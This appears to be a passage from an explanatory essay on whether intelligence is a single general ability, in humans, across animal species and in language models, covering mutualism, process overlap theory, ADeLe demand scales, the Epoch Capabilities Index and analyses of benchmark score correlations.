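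Godfrey Thomson proposed an explanation of the second kind in 1916. He supposed that the mind has a great many small processes and that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping samples of them. For example, suppose there are 100 independent processes and a person's score on a test is the sum of the strengths of the processes it uses. If one test uses a random 81 of them and another uses a random 49, the tests share about 40. Their correlation is the number shared divided by √(81 × 49), which comes to 0.63.

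The same figure equals √0.81 × √0.49, or 0.9 × 0.7. Each test therefore behaves as if it had a loading on a general factor equal to the square root of the share of processes it uses. A researcher who analysed many such tests would find one general factor, even though the model contains no general ability.

Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised three objections to this theory. First, some very narrow tests have high loadings, though they presumably use few processes. Second, some tests that look unrelated correlate highly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly. Third, brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest, which would be surprising if every ability used a large share of the same processes. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that the first two findings are robust. The third is a problem mainly for versions of the theory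 in which the samples are large and random.

Another explanation is that abilities help each other grow. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow more explanations, for example, and understanding more helps her learn new words. In 2006, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, expressed this idea, which they call mutualism, with equations that biologists use for interacting species:

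dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ, summed over all other abilities *j*.

Here xᵢ is the level of ability *i*, aᵢ is how fast it grows, Kᵢ is the limit it would reach without help, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps it. Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, which happens when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

In their main simulation, 1,000 people each have 16 abilities, the limits are independent, and every Mᵢⱼ is 0.05. Solving the equations gives each ability a final level proportional to its own limit plus a fifth of the sum of all 16 limits. That sum is the same for all of a person's abilities, so someone with a few high limits ends up somewhat better at everything. The abilities correlate at about 0.5, and one general factor fits them well. When the abilities don't help each other, the correlations disappear.

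Van der Maas and colleagues also simulated people whose abilities didn't help each other but whose limits were correlated, as they might be if one underlying resource affected all those limits. The results looked almost the same. In some cases the two models imply identical correlations, so a table like Spearman's can't show which is correct.

Evidence about development might help test mutualism, the theory that the general factor arises because abilities help each other grow. Mutualism implies that early scores should predict adult scores poorly, and tests in the first three years of life have almost no correlation with tests at 18. Gilles Gignac objects that the general factor is already stable from the age of three, before mutual help has had much time to work, but van der Maas and colleagues dispute his premise. Mutualism requires only weak help between abilities, and works even if some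 hinder each other, so Kilov's evidence that practice at one task does little for others need not count against it.

*Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) develops Thomson's idea. It distinguishes processes that serve many kinds of task, such as controlling attention and keeping information in mind, from those that serve only one kind, such as handling words or shapes. Burgoyne (2022) explains that all tests correlate because they draw on the general processes, but only tests with similar content share the specialised ones. This is why two verbal tests usually correlate more highly than a verbal test and a spatial one.

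The theory doesn't require a process that every test uses. Suppose a verbal test uses general processes 1 and 2, a spatial test uses 2 and 3, and a number test uses 1 and 3, and each test also uses one specialised process of its own. If the processes are independent and contribute equally to scores, any two tests correlate at one third, because they share one of their three processes. A single general factor fits these correlations perfectly, even though no process contributes to all three tests.

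A century of research has not produced agreement about what *g* is. *Getting Spearman off the skyhook*, a reply to Kovacs and Conway, suggests that *g* may be only an index of many biological processes but is probably a real trait at the psychological level. Genetic evidence doesn't settle the question. Deary and colleagues report that a general genetic factor explains about 58 per cent of the genetic variation across seven cognitive tests. A general ability would explain this, but so would mutualism, because a gene that raised the limit of one ability would indirectly improve the others.

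These explanations differ mainly in what a high score means. If there is a general ability, two people with the same overall score have a similar amount of that ability. On the other accounts, one may score well because of a good memory and the other because of a gift for language, so Kovacs and Conway (2019) treat IQ as an index of specific abilities. But the factor would rank people in the same order and predict the same examination results whichever account is correct. Psychologists have found a pattern that supports an overall ranking of people, but they haven't shown that a single ability produces it.

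### The ladder of nature

For centuries, people ranked animals on a "ladder of nature" with humans at the top. In 1969 William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell argued that psychologists still relied on this ladder when they compared a fish, a rat, a cat and a monkey as if these were stages in the evolution of intelligence. The four animals are on separate branches of the evolutionary tree. Cats did not descend from rats, nor monkeys from cats, and all four lineages have been evolving for the same length of time since their last common ancestor.

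This removes one reason to expect a single ranking of species, but it doesn't rule one out. Two species can be ranked on a trait even if neither descended from the other, as cheetahs and tortoises can be ranked by speed.

In the 1980s, the psychologist Euan Macphail proposed that, apart from humans, who have language, vertebrate species do not differ in intelligence. An animal may fail a test because it can't see the stimulus well, can't make the required movement or doesn't much want the reward. Macphail argued that experimenters had not ruled out such explanations for any of the apparent differences between species. For example, early experiments suggested that fish, unlike rats, do not improve when the experimenter repeatedly switches which of two options earns food, but goldfish did improve in later experiments under other training conditions.

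Macphail was right to worry about test conditions, since the same AI model scored differently in two harnesses. But a failure to prove that species differ is not evidence that they are equal, and a defender of equality can always suggest another flaw in the test. It would also be a remarkable coincidence if animals with such different brains and ways of life were exactly equal. Macphail's view also keeps the single scale, with nearly every vertebrate at the same point on it.

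### General factors within and between species

Researchers have since looked for general factors in animals by giving many members of one species the same set of tasks. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* lists reports of such factors in non-human primates, mice, dogs and some birds, typically accounting for around 40 per cent of the variation. It adds that the mechanisms behind these factors may differ between species, since other animals may rely more on learned associations and humans more on rules.

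In "The evolution of general intelligence", a 2017 review, Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik argued that general intelligence is not unique to humans. The evidence is less consistent for other animals than for people. In 2010 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave a set of tasks to about a hundred chimpanzees and found no general factor. In 2014 William Hopkins and colleagues gave the same set to another group of chimpanzees and found one.

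The figure of 40 per cent may also overstate how similar animals are to people. Many animal studies measure the general factor by the largest "principal component", the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. If *k* tests all correlate at *r*, this component's share of the variation is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. A share of 40 per cent therefore requires an average correlation of 0.25 with five tests, but 0.37 with twenty. Even five uncorrelated tests would give a share of 20 per cent.

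In 2020 Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues avoided this problem by looking at the correlations directly. The average of 555 correlations from animal studies was 0.185, less than half the usual figure for people. They concluded that support for general intelligence in animals is relatively weak. Poor measurement may explain some of the difference, because an animal often attempts each task only a few times. But other factors could raise the correlations, since a bold or hungry animal may do better at every task without being more intelligent.

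A factor within a species ranks its members, but ranking species requires a factor across species, which Burkart and colleagues treat as a separate question. Their evidence includes a 2011 study in which Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland counted published reports of five kinds of behaviour in 62 primate species: innovation, learning from others, tool use, extracting hidden food, and deception. Species with many reports of one kind tended to have many of the others, even after the researchers allowed for confounders such as how much each species had been studied. Species that scored high overall also tended to have larger brains and to learn better in captivity.

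This is much better evidence for ranking species than the ladder of nature was, because the five measures mostly agreed when they could have disagreed. But it covers only primates, which have similar senses and hands, and only behaviour that people already regarded as clever. Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird, hides seeds in thousands of places and finds many of them months later. The correlations could have been much weaker if the measures had included memory for hiding places and the species had included birds. Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the cause of the correlations is disputed here too, since separate abilities could have evolved together in primates without a general ability behind them.

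### From ranking members of a group to ranking groups

Even a perfect general factor within each of two species would not show how to compare them. Suppose two dogs and two crows attempt a scent-tracking task and a puzzle box, with these invented scores:

| Animal | Scent | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | 70 | 20 |
| Dog 2 | 90 | 40 |
| Crow 1 | 10 | 60 |
| Crow 2 | 30 | 80 |

Dog 2 beats Dog 1 by 20 marks at both tasks, and Crow 2 beats Crow 1 by the same margin. Within each species, one factor accounts for all the variation. But neither factor can be used to rank Dog 2 against Crow 2. Dog 2 is 60 marks ahead at scent and 40 behind at the puzzle, so it has the higher weighted average only if scent gets more than 0.4 of the weight. Across all four animals, the correlation between scores on the two tasks is −0.71.

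A general factor describes how the members of a group differ from one another. A trait that they all have to the same degree, such as a dog's basic equipment for smelling, does not affect the factor, however much it contributes to their success. For the same reason, as van der Maas and colleagues point out, a single factor in people's scores does not imply that the brain has a single module for general intelligence.

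Scores on a general factor are also relative to the group. An IQ of 115 means a person is one standard deviation above the human average. We could define a dog IQ in the same way, and many dogs would score 115, but they would not be as intelligent as people who score 115.

To compare members of two groups on a factor, researchers need evidence that the factor works the same way in both. Kaufman checked whether tests had the same loadings in different age groups before comparing the factors across ages. The dogs and crows would pass that check, because a step up the factor adds 20 marks on both tasks in either species. But comparing levels also requires that a dog and a crow at the same point on the factor have the same expected score on each task. The average dog scores 80 and 30 on the two tasks, and the average crow scores 20 and 70, so the two species' factors don't share a scale on which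 to compare the animals.

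## Measuring separate abilities against the demands of tasks

The dogs and crows had no common scale because each animal's position on its factor depended on the other members of its species. Researchers could build a scale from the tasks instead. For example, they could rate tasks by how fine a sense of smell they require, and find the rating at which an animal starts to fail. A dog and a crow would each have one level for smell and another for solving puzzles, and these levels wouldn't depend on how other dogs and crows performed.

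Some AI researchers take a middle position in the dispute. They report a capability profile, which lists an agent's levels on several separate abilities, and use it to predict how the agent will do at tasks it has never attempted. They want to say more about an agent than its score on one test, without trying to rank all agents on a single scale.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), a method of this kind for language models. *Nature* published a later version of the paper in 2026.

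### From answers to ability levels

ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, reading comprehension and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual an item is and how long a competent person would take to complete it. Each scale runs from 0, meaning no demand, to 5 or more, with a description and three examples for every level. In a classic test of social understanding, Sally leaves her marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the person taking the test must say where Sally will look for it. This item might demand level 4 of understanding other minds but level 0 of reasoning about quantities.

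Every item gets a rating on every scale. According to Zhou and colleagues, one question about a 58-year-old man demands level 5 of applied science (which includes medicine), 4 of natural science, 3 of logical reasoning and 0 of spatial reasoning.

The full set has 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks, and needed nearly 290,000 ratings. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, make all of them. To check these, five of the authors rated 50 items on each scale, with three people rating each item. Their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 counts as good, and was lowest, at 0.70, for knowledge of social science. They then met to settle their differences, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed with the settled ratings at 0.86 on average. GPT-4o therefore applies the descriptions much as their authors do, but this doesn't prove that its ratings are correct, and Zhou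 and colleagues say there is no ground truth to compare them with.

Fifteen language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek then attempted the items. To find a model's level on one ability, Zhou and colleagues kept only the items on which no other demand was higher, so that a failure was more likely to reflect a lack of that ability. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each demand level. The model's ability level is the demand at which the curve falls to 50 per cent. METR calculates its time horizons in a similar way, but uses only one demand, the time a task takes people.

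Meta's Llama 3.1 405B answered 62 per cent of about 3,800 natural science items correctly and had an ability level of 4.3. Zhou and colleagues point out that if the test contained 500 copies of each level-5 item, the percentage would drop below 40. The ability level would stay at 4.3, because the model would still succeed as often at each level. The number of hard items in a test therefore affects the ability level less than it affects the percentage.

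The profiles show differences that a single percentage would not show. Larger models generally had more knowledge, while models trained to reason step by step were better at logic and mathematics. Some small reasoning models were therefore better than larger models at reasoning but knew less. Ranking such models overall still requires deciding how much weight to give each ability.

The ratings also show that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it measures. The ADeLe Team used them to compare the abilities that 14 benchmarks were supposed to measure with those they did measure. The overlap was never more than 40 per cent, and nine of the benchmarks had none. For example, a civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on several other abilities, so a model could fail it through lack of knowledge as well as poor reasoning.

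### One prediction, worked through

Zhou and colleagues illustrate prediction with a system whose levels on four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item whose demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. Suppose that the abilities are logic, medical knowledge, reading and arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues offer a simple formula for turning each comparison into a chance of success:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *d*)),

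where *a* is the system's level and *d* is the item's demand. When the two are equal, the chance is one half.

| Ability | System's level | Item's demand | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| Medical knowledge | 2 | 4 | 12% |
| Reading | 4 | 1 | 95% |
| Arithmetic | 2 | 0 | 88% |

Zhou and colleagues predict that the system will fail, because its second ability falls short. The strength of that prediction depends on how we combine the four chances. If a system can't make up for missing knowledge at all, its chance of success is at most 12 per cent. The ordinary average of the four figures is 67 per cent. Their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, is lower, at 52 per cent, because low values affect it more.

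With all 18 scales and an allowance for lucky guesses, a compromise between these two averages was best at distinguishing the models' successes from their failures. In the example it gives 57 per cent, which is not a confident prediction of failure. The profile still helps to explain any failure and suggests what to improve. Raising the system's medical knowledge to level 4 would increase the geometric mean from 52 to 74 per cent.

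Evaluators have to choose how to combine the four chances, much as they did with marks for chess and translation. They can test their choice for the chances by comparing predictions with results, but no such test can show how much chess should count towards overall intelligence.

### Tasks that the system has never attempted

For their main results, Zhou and colleagues used more flexible predictors than this formula. They trained one for each language model, using the items' 18 demand ratings and a rating of how hard the answer was to guess. They compared these with two predictors that worked from the question's text. One used averages of numbers that represent the meanings of words, and the other was a small language model retrained for the task.

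The table gives the probability that a predictor assigns a higher chance of success to an item the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor would score 1. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Word averages | Retrained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
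| Items from unfamiliar tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Items from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

The predictor that uses demand ratings did no better than the retrained language model on familiar tasks, but it did better on tasks and benchmarks from which it had seen no items. Its estimates of the chance of success were also more accurate, off by about 4 percentage points on average on unfamiliar benchmarks, compared with 12 for the retrained language model.

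These results show that evaluators can use performance-relative judgements to predict how an agent will do on tasks it hasn't attempted, contrary to a common objection. A single judgement isn't enough for this, but evaluators who have many results and a description of what each task demanded can rate a new task and estimate the agent's chance of success without knowing how intelligent it is overall.

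The predictions were less accurate for less familiar items, and their accuracy varied between models. For o1, then OpenAI's best reasoning model and the most accurate of the 15 models tested, the demand ratings scored 0.710 on unfamiliar benchmarks and the retrained language model scored 0.704. Zhou and colleagues think the test had too few items hard enough for the strongest models. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models have appeared since. Even the unfamiliar benchmarks consisted entirely of written questions with clear answers, so the results don't show that ADeLe can predict success at running a project or controlling a robot.

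Some of the predictive power comes from features unrelated to cognitive ability. A predictor that used only an item's unusualness, its length and how hard it was to guess scored 0.742 on familiar tasks and 0.644 on unfamiliar benchmarks. A predictor that used the other 16 ratings, which cover cognitive ability and knowledge, scored 0.827 and 0.731, so those ratings contribute a good deal more.

Zhou and colleagues also compare their method with one that uses a model's average accuracy as its chance of success on every item, which scores 0.5 because it can't distinguish one item from another. But this comparison is unfair to defenders of the single scale, who could also rate items by overall difficulty and expect a system to fail more often on the harder ones. The ADeLe Team says one dimension has limited predictive power. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues added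 the most useful ratings first, and predictions for unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks kept improving until they had added about eight.

Even this doesn't prove that the systems have eight separate abilities. An older psychometric model, the linear logistic test model, calculates each item's difficulty from several demands but gives each person only one ability. If AI systems also had only one ability each, many ratings would still help to predict which items are hard, but all the systems would find the same items hard. The crossing profiles are better evidence for separate abilities because they show different systems failing at different things. Researchers disagree about how many factors underlie AI scores.

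### Who chooses the abilities

Zhou and colleagues started with a list of 14 abilities drawn from research on people, animals and AI. They dropped those that don't apply to text, such as processing sounds, and split several of the others. They added the fields of knowledge because the cognitive abilities couldn't account for success in scientific subjects. They don't regard the list as final and acknowledge that every such list reflects a culture, partly because people have to be able to understand it.

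In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a framework of ten "cognitive faculties", including perception, reasoning and memory, for comparing AI systems with people. The list is based on the mental processes that enable people to deal with a complex and changing world. *Humanitas ex machina*, an essay critical of the framework, objects that even as a list of human faculties it leaves out creativity, which DeepMind's researchers admit they don't know where to put. The essay also argues that all intelligence looks uneven from the point of view of another kind. For example, a dog that judged people by their ability to distinguish smells would rate them poorly.

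How much an omission matters depends on what the list is for. Leaving out creativity is a serious gap if researchers want to establish that a machine can do everything people can. If they want to predict success at particular tasks, the omission matters only if a creativity rating would improve their predictions. The ADeLe Team criticises DeepMind's framework for lacking general scales that would allow such predictions.

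The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has another list of abilities, on which experts assign levels to AI systems instead of calculating them from test results. In the ADeLe Team's experience, the initial choice of abilities is "not that relevant" as long as evaluators build predictive models and use them to select the abilities that matter. Results in the supplement suggest that the choice matters somewhat. With the simple formula from the worked example and its best method of averaging, ADeLe's ratings scored 0.757, compared with 0.700 for ratings based on Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of educational goals, and 0.671 for ratings based on six types of task that people give to language models.

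Predictive accuracy can therefore rule out some lists of abilities, but it isn't always enough to choose between the rest. When Zhou and colleagues merged their ratings into 11 broader ones, the score on unfamiliar benchmarks barely changed, from 0.747 to 0.745, and using only their six most useful ratings gave 0.742. *Scales++* (2025), which uses the scales to select small samples of benchmark items, has 16 of them.

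These differences matter little for prediction, but they would change a count of the abilities at which one system is better than another. ADeLe has three scales for metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking and knowledge), and the broader version has one. A system that is better at all three would lead on three abilities in ADeLe but only one in the broader version. Replacing chess with blitz, standard and correspondence chess changes a count of tasks in the same way. Averaging a profile into one number would also make the result depend on how the abilities are divided.

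### Ratings based on what people find hard

Zhou and colleagues emphasise that a system's ability levels don't depend on which other AI systems are tested. This avoids a problem with general factors, which can change whenever researchers add new systems to the comparison. ADeLe can also measure an ability that every system has to the same degree, which a general factor would miss.

But the scales do depend on people. As a rule of thumb, each step up a scale is supposed to leave about a tenth as many people able to answer. Zhou and colleagues based this rule partly on education statistics, and the levels of knowledge correspond roughly to elementary, middle and high school, undergraduate and graduate education. They also intend level 6 to be twice as demanding as level 3. But the raters only sorted items into levels, so these ratios come from the design of the scales rather than from measurement.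 Stevens's warning about treating rankings as if they had equal units applies here too.

A scale based on people may be a poor guide to an unfamiliar system. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers is very hard for a person but trivial for a calculator. A human rater would probably give a picture the same rating as an altered copy that fools an image classifier, so the rating couldn't explain why the classifier recognised only the original. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with language models, which sometimes answer a question correctly but get it wrong when it is reworded, even though both versions would typically get the same ratings.

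Evaluators can check whether the ratings suit a system by plotting its success rate against the rated demand. If the system did as well on items that are hard for people as on easy ones, the curve would be flat and the ratings wouldn't predict its failures. For each scale, Zhou and colleagues looked only at items on which that scale's demand was at least as high as any other. The models they tested tended to succeed less often as demands rose on every scale except spatial reasoning. This suggests that what people find hard is a fair guide to what is hard for language models. That may be because language models learn from human writing, so the same ratings might be much less useful for a system that learned differently.

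GPT-4o rated the items and was also one of the 15 models tested, but there is no strong reason to think that its own ratings favoured it. Although the demand ratings predicted its successes better than those of any other model, the two predictors that didn't use the ratings were also most accurate for GPT-4o.

### Irregular failures and generality

Suppose that one system solves every problem up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it, and another solves half the problems at every difficulty. Giving both the same ability level would hide this difference. In 2021 José Hernández-Orallo, who later worked on ADeLe, and several co-authors proposed measuring an agent's capability (how much it can do) separately from its generality (how consistently it succeeds up to a given difficulty).

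Let ψ(*h*) be the share of problems of difficulty *h* that an agent solves. Then

capability Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*

average difficulty of successes *H* = (1/Ψ) ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h*

spread *S* = √(Ψ(2*H* − Ψ))

generality = 1/*S*.

Capability is the area under the curve of success against difficulty. If an agent solves everything up to difficulty Ψ and nothing harder, the average difficulty of its successes is Ψ/2, the spread is zero, and generality is infinite. If the agent fails some easy problems and solves some hard ones, this average is higher, so the spread is larger and generality is lower.

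In this invented example, difficulty runs from 0 to 10, and half the problems at every difficulty are algebra and half are geometry.

| Agent | What it solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Everything up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Q | All the algebra, none of the geometry | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| R | Everything up to difficulty 2 | 2 | 0 | Infinite |

Capability and generality are measured separately because P and Q are equally capable but differ in generality, while P and R are equally general but differ in capability. The phrase "general intelligence" combines the two, which makes it hard to describe a system like R that can do a wide range of simple things. The generality measure also shows that Q is a specialist without anyone sorting the problems by subject, because Q's ignorance of geometry makes it fail easy problems.

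This kind of generality is a property of an individual, unlike the general factor in human test scores. In one of the team's experiments, 496 people attempted 23 mazes. No single factor explained more than about 12 per cent of the variation in their results, but some individuals were very general. About 13 per cent of the participants did worse on easy mazes than on hard ones, so people, like machines, can fail irregularly.

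The team also compared 48 people with 12 computer programs on letter puzzles, such as finding the next letter in a series. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series with regular steps but failed easy ones that followed another pattern.

An agent with irregular failures may have an ability level that is stable under some changes to the test but not others. If evaluators replace some of the geometry so that algebra makes up three-quarters of the problems at every difficulty, Q's capability rises from 5 to 7.5 although Q hasn't changed, while P's stays at 5. Similarly, ADeLe's ability levels would not change if evaluators added more copies of the hardest items, but they could if evaluators chose different items to represent each level.

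Separate scales for algebra and geometry would solve the problem for Q, but a system might also have gaps within algebra. For such a system, an ability level summarizes results on a particular mix of items. Reporting the spread alongside the level would warn readers of this, since the level depends much less on the mix when the spread is small.

Generality and capability also depend on how researchers measure difficulty. In another experiment, the team compared 419 programs that identified species of iris from the length and width of the flower's parts. One measure of difficulty was how many of the ten most similar flowers belonged to another species. The other was how many steps a decision tree needed to classify the flower. Although the flowers and the programs' answers were the same in both comparisons, a neural network had the highest capability on the first measure, and a linear discriminant,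 a much simpler method, had the highest on the second.

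## Whether AI systems' test scores reflect one ability

Developers and independent evaluators have tested thousands of language models on the same benchmarks. If we treat each model as a test-taker, we can look for a positive manifold and a general factor with the methods psychologists use for people.

Ilić and Gignac looked for a general factor in AI test scores from March 2024. They started with 3,862 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies, which left 591. Each model had scores on twelve tests of commonsense reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive. They averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people, and a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in scores. Ilić and Gignac had also expected to find four narrower abilities, but the data supported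 only one, which combined reading and specialised knowledge.

The general factor was so strong partly because of the tests. Many had hundreds of questions, which reduces measurement error, and the average correlation among the six shortest tests was only 0.63. Nine of the twelve tests came from one benchmark, MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. None tested spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac accept that a more varied set might have produced a weaker factor, but they point out that even the verbal parts of a standard human IQ test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60. They leave open whether the factor measures intelligence or "achievement" (what a model has picked up in training), a distinction Chollet would also insist on.

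Other researchers have found a large general factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures for the answers that more than 4,000 models gave on six benchmarks. They preferred one with a strong general factor and a smaller factor for each benchmark.

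An earlier analysis by Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning) among 29 models. But *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the comprehension factor correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning. Factors that correlate positively may share a general factor, as narrower abilities do in people. So researchers who report different numbers of factors may agree that models differ mainly along one dimension, and disagree only about how much they differ in other ways.

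### One number for each model

The best-known attempt to put language models on a single scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They give each model *m* one capability, C, and each benchmark *b* one difficulty, D, and assume that

score(*m*, *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

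A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. The slope α, which differs between benchmarks, determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores.

In their results, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For two invented benchmarks with a slope of 2, the formula gives these scores:

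| Benchmark | Difficulty | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 1.5 | 55% | 91% |
| Harder | 3.0 | 6% | 33% |

The method can compare models that never took the same test, if other models' scores link the tests. This matters because developers stop using benchmarks once their models have mastered them. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

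Under the formula, a model with a higher capability has a higher expected score on every benchmark. The three agents from earlier could not fit this pattern, because A beats B at chess but loses to B at translation. The index would give A and B one number each, and those numbers would predict the wrong result on at least one of the two tasks. How well the formula fits real scores is therefore a test of whether models differ in the way A and B do.

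The formula fits the scores fairly well. It accounted for an average of 71 per cent of the variation among benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 per cent among those with more than 40. Ho and colleagues had used the same scores to estimate the capabilities, so we can't tell from these figures how well the index would predict scores on an entirely new test. Ho and colleagues also checked the capabilities against METR's time horizons. Capability accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 per cent for individual benchmarks.

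Some models departed from the predictions in consistent ways. Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google DeepMind's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot fully describe a model's capabilities. They assumed a single number because it was the simplest way to find out whether combining benchmarks would give informative results.

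A capability value has no meaning by itself, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would fit the scores equally well. For the public index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. Epoch says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but this relies on the assumption that scores on every benchmark rise along the same kind of S-shaped curve. A different kind of curve could change the distances between models while keeping their order.

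Epoch also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its field, and it publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For example, a model with a general score of 155 could do as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model at 160. Together, the general score and the separate indices form a short profile of a model's capabilities.

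### A second, smaller dimension

Another argument for the index is that different benchmarks rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks, each pair of which shared at least five models, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. It sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If models' abilities in mathematics and coding varied independently, the median for pairs in different categories would be close to zero.

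Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of benchmark scores. The first component accounted for about half of the variation in scores, and a single number based on it leaves out the rest. The benchmarks that made large contributions to this component all had similar, positive weights, so it resembles a plain average.

The second component was much smaller and only borderline statistically significant. It gave positive weights to agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out tasks such as operating a computer or doing office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI.

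The first component's share is lower than the 66 and 75 per cent in the other analyses, but these figures can't show that one set of models is less unified than another, because Epoch used more varied benchmarks, including some with images and some with long practical tasks. Epoch also had to fill in many missing scores with estimates based on similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they were.

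### Whether the general factor is weakening

If one ability explained all the scores, we might expect the general factor to stay strong as models improved. Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, thinks it has weakened. He sorted models into four periods and analysed their scores on benchmarks of general knowledge (MMLU), school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and programming (HumanEval).

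| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Krakauer suggests that a second dimension was emerging, because these models excel at hard mathematics and science while others rely more on knowledge from training. Before that, he argues, the leading developers all built larger models and trained them on more data, so their models improved at everything together.

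The last row covers only four models, so it can't support much. Krakauer says that his small samples make rigorous conclusions provisional, and that the second dimension remains only suggestive. As a check, he shuffled the scores on each test at random among the models, which removes any real connection between the tests. With seven models and four tests, the first component still reached 64 per cent in about one shuffle in twenty. With four models it would do so more often. The last row's 64 per cent is therefore weak evidence that the general factor has declined, and would be equally weak evidence that one exists.

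The tests may also have become too easy. When all the best models score above 90 per cent, the differences between them are small and depend more on chance. This lowers the correlations even if the abilities are as closely related as before. Krakauer notes that a saturated test is useless for this kind of analysis, and some of his tests were close to saturation by the last period.

Krakauer's comparison of the second and third periods is better supported. It includes seven models from each period and adds a fifth test, GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92 to 77 per cent, which corresponds to a fall in the average correlation between tests from roughly 0.90 to 0.71. For any one pair of tests, a difference of that size between two groups of seven models would not be unusual. The ten pairs formed by the five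 tests are stronger evidence together, but they all come from the same 14 models. Krakauer found only one statistically significant component in each period.

Krakauer also removed the general factor. Seven of the ten correlations became negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concludes that the general factor conceals trade-offs, such as one between knowledge and programming. But most of this effect comes from the subtraction itself. If we subtract a student's average mark from each of her marks, the remainders add up to zero, so some must be negative unless all are zero. Similarly, if five tests contribute about equally to the factor and have similar amounts of variation left over, the remaining correlations have to average about −0.25, whether or not the abilities compete.

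Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science at 0.59, and school arithmetic with programming at 0.53. This suggests that models have some narrower strengths, one in hard reasoning and one in routine step-by-step work, in addition to whatever the general factor measures.

### Why good models tend to be good at everything

Newer language models do better than older ones on nearly every test, so scores on different tests correlate when old and new models are grouped together. Epoch warns that benchmarks with results from many years of models tend to correlate more highly for this reason. The same problem would arise if a researcher tested children aged 5 to 15 as one group. Vocabulary, arithmetic and sprinting speed would all correlate, because older children do better at all three.

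A researcher can reduce this effect by comparing each model's scores with those expected for its release date. When Krakauer did this with 19 models and five tests, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent. All ten correlations between tests stayed positive, averaging 0.71. So the passage of time inflates the general factor but doesn't fully account for it, at least among these models.

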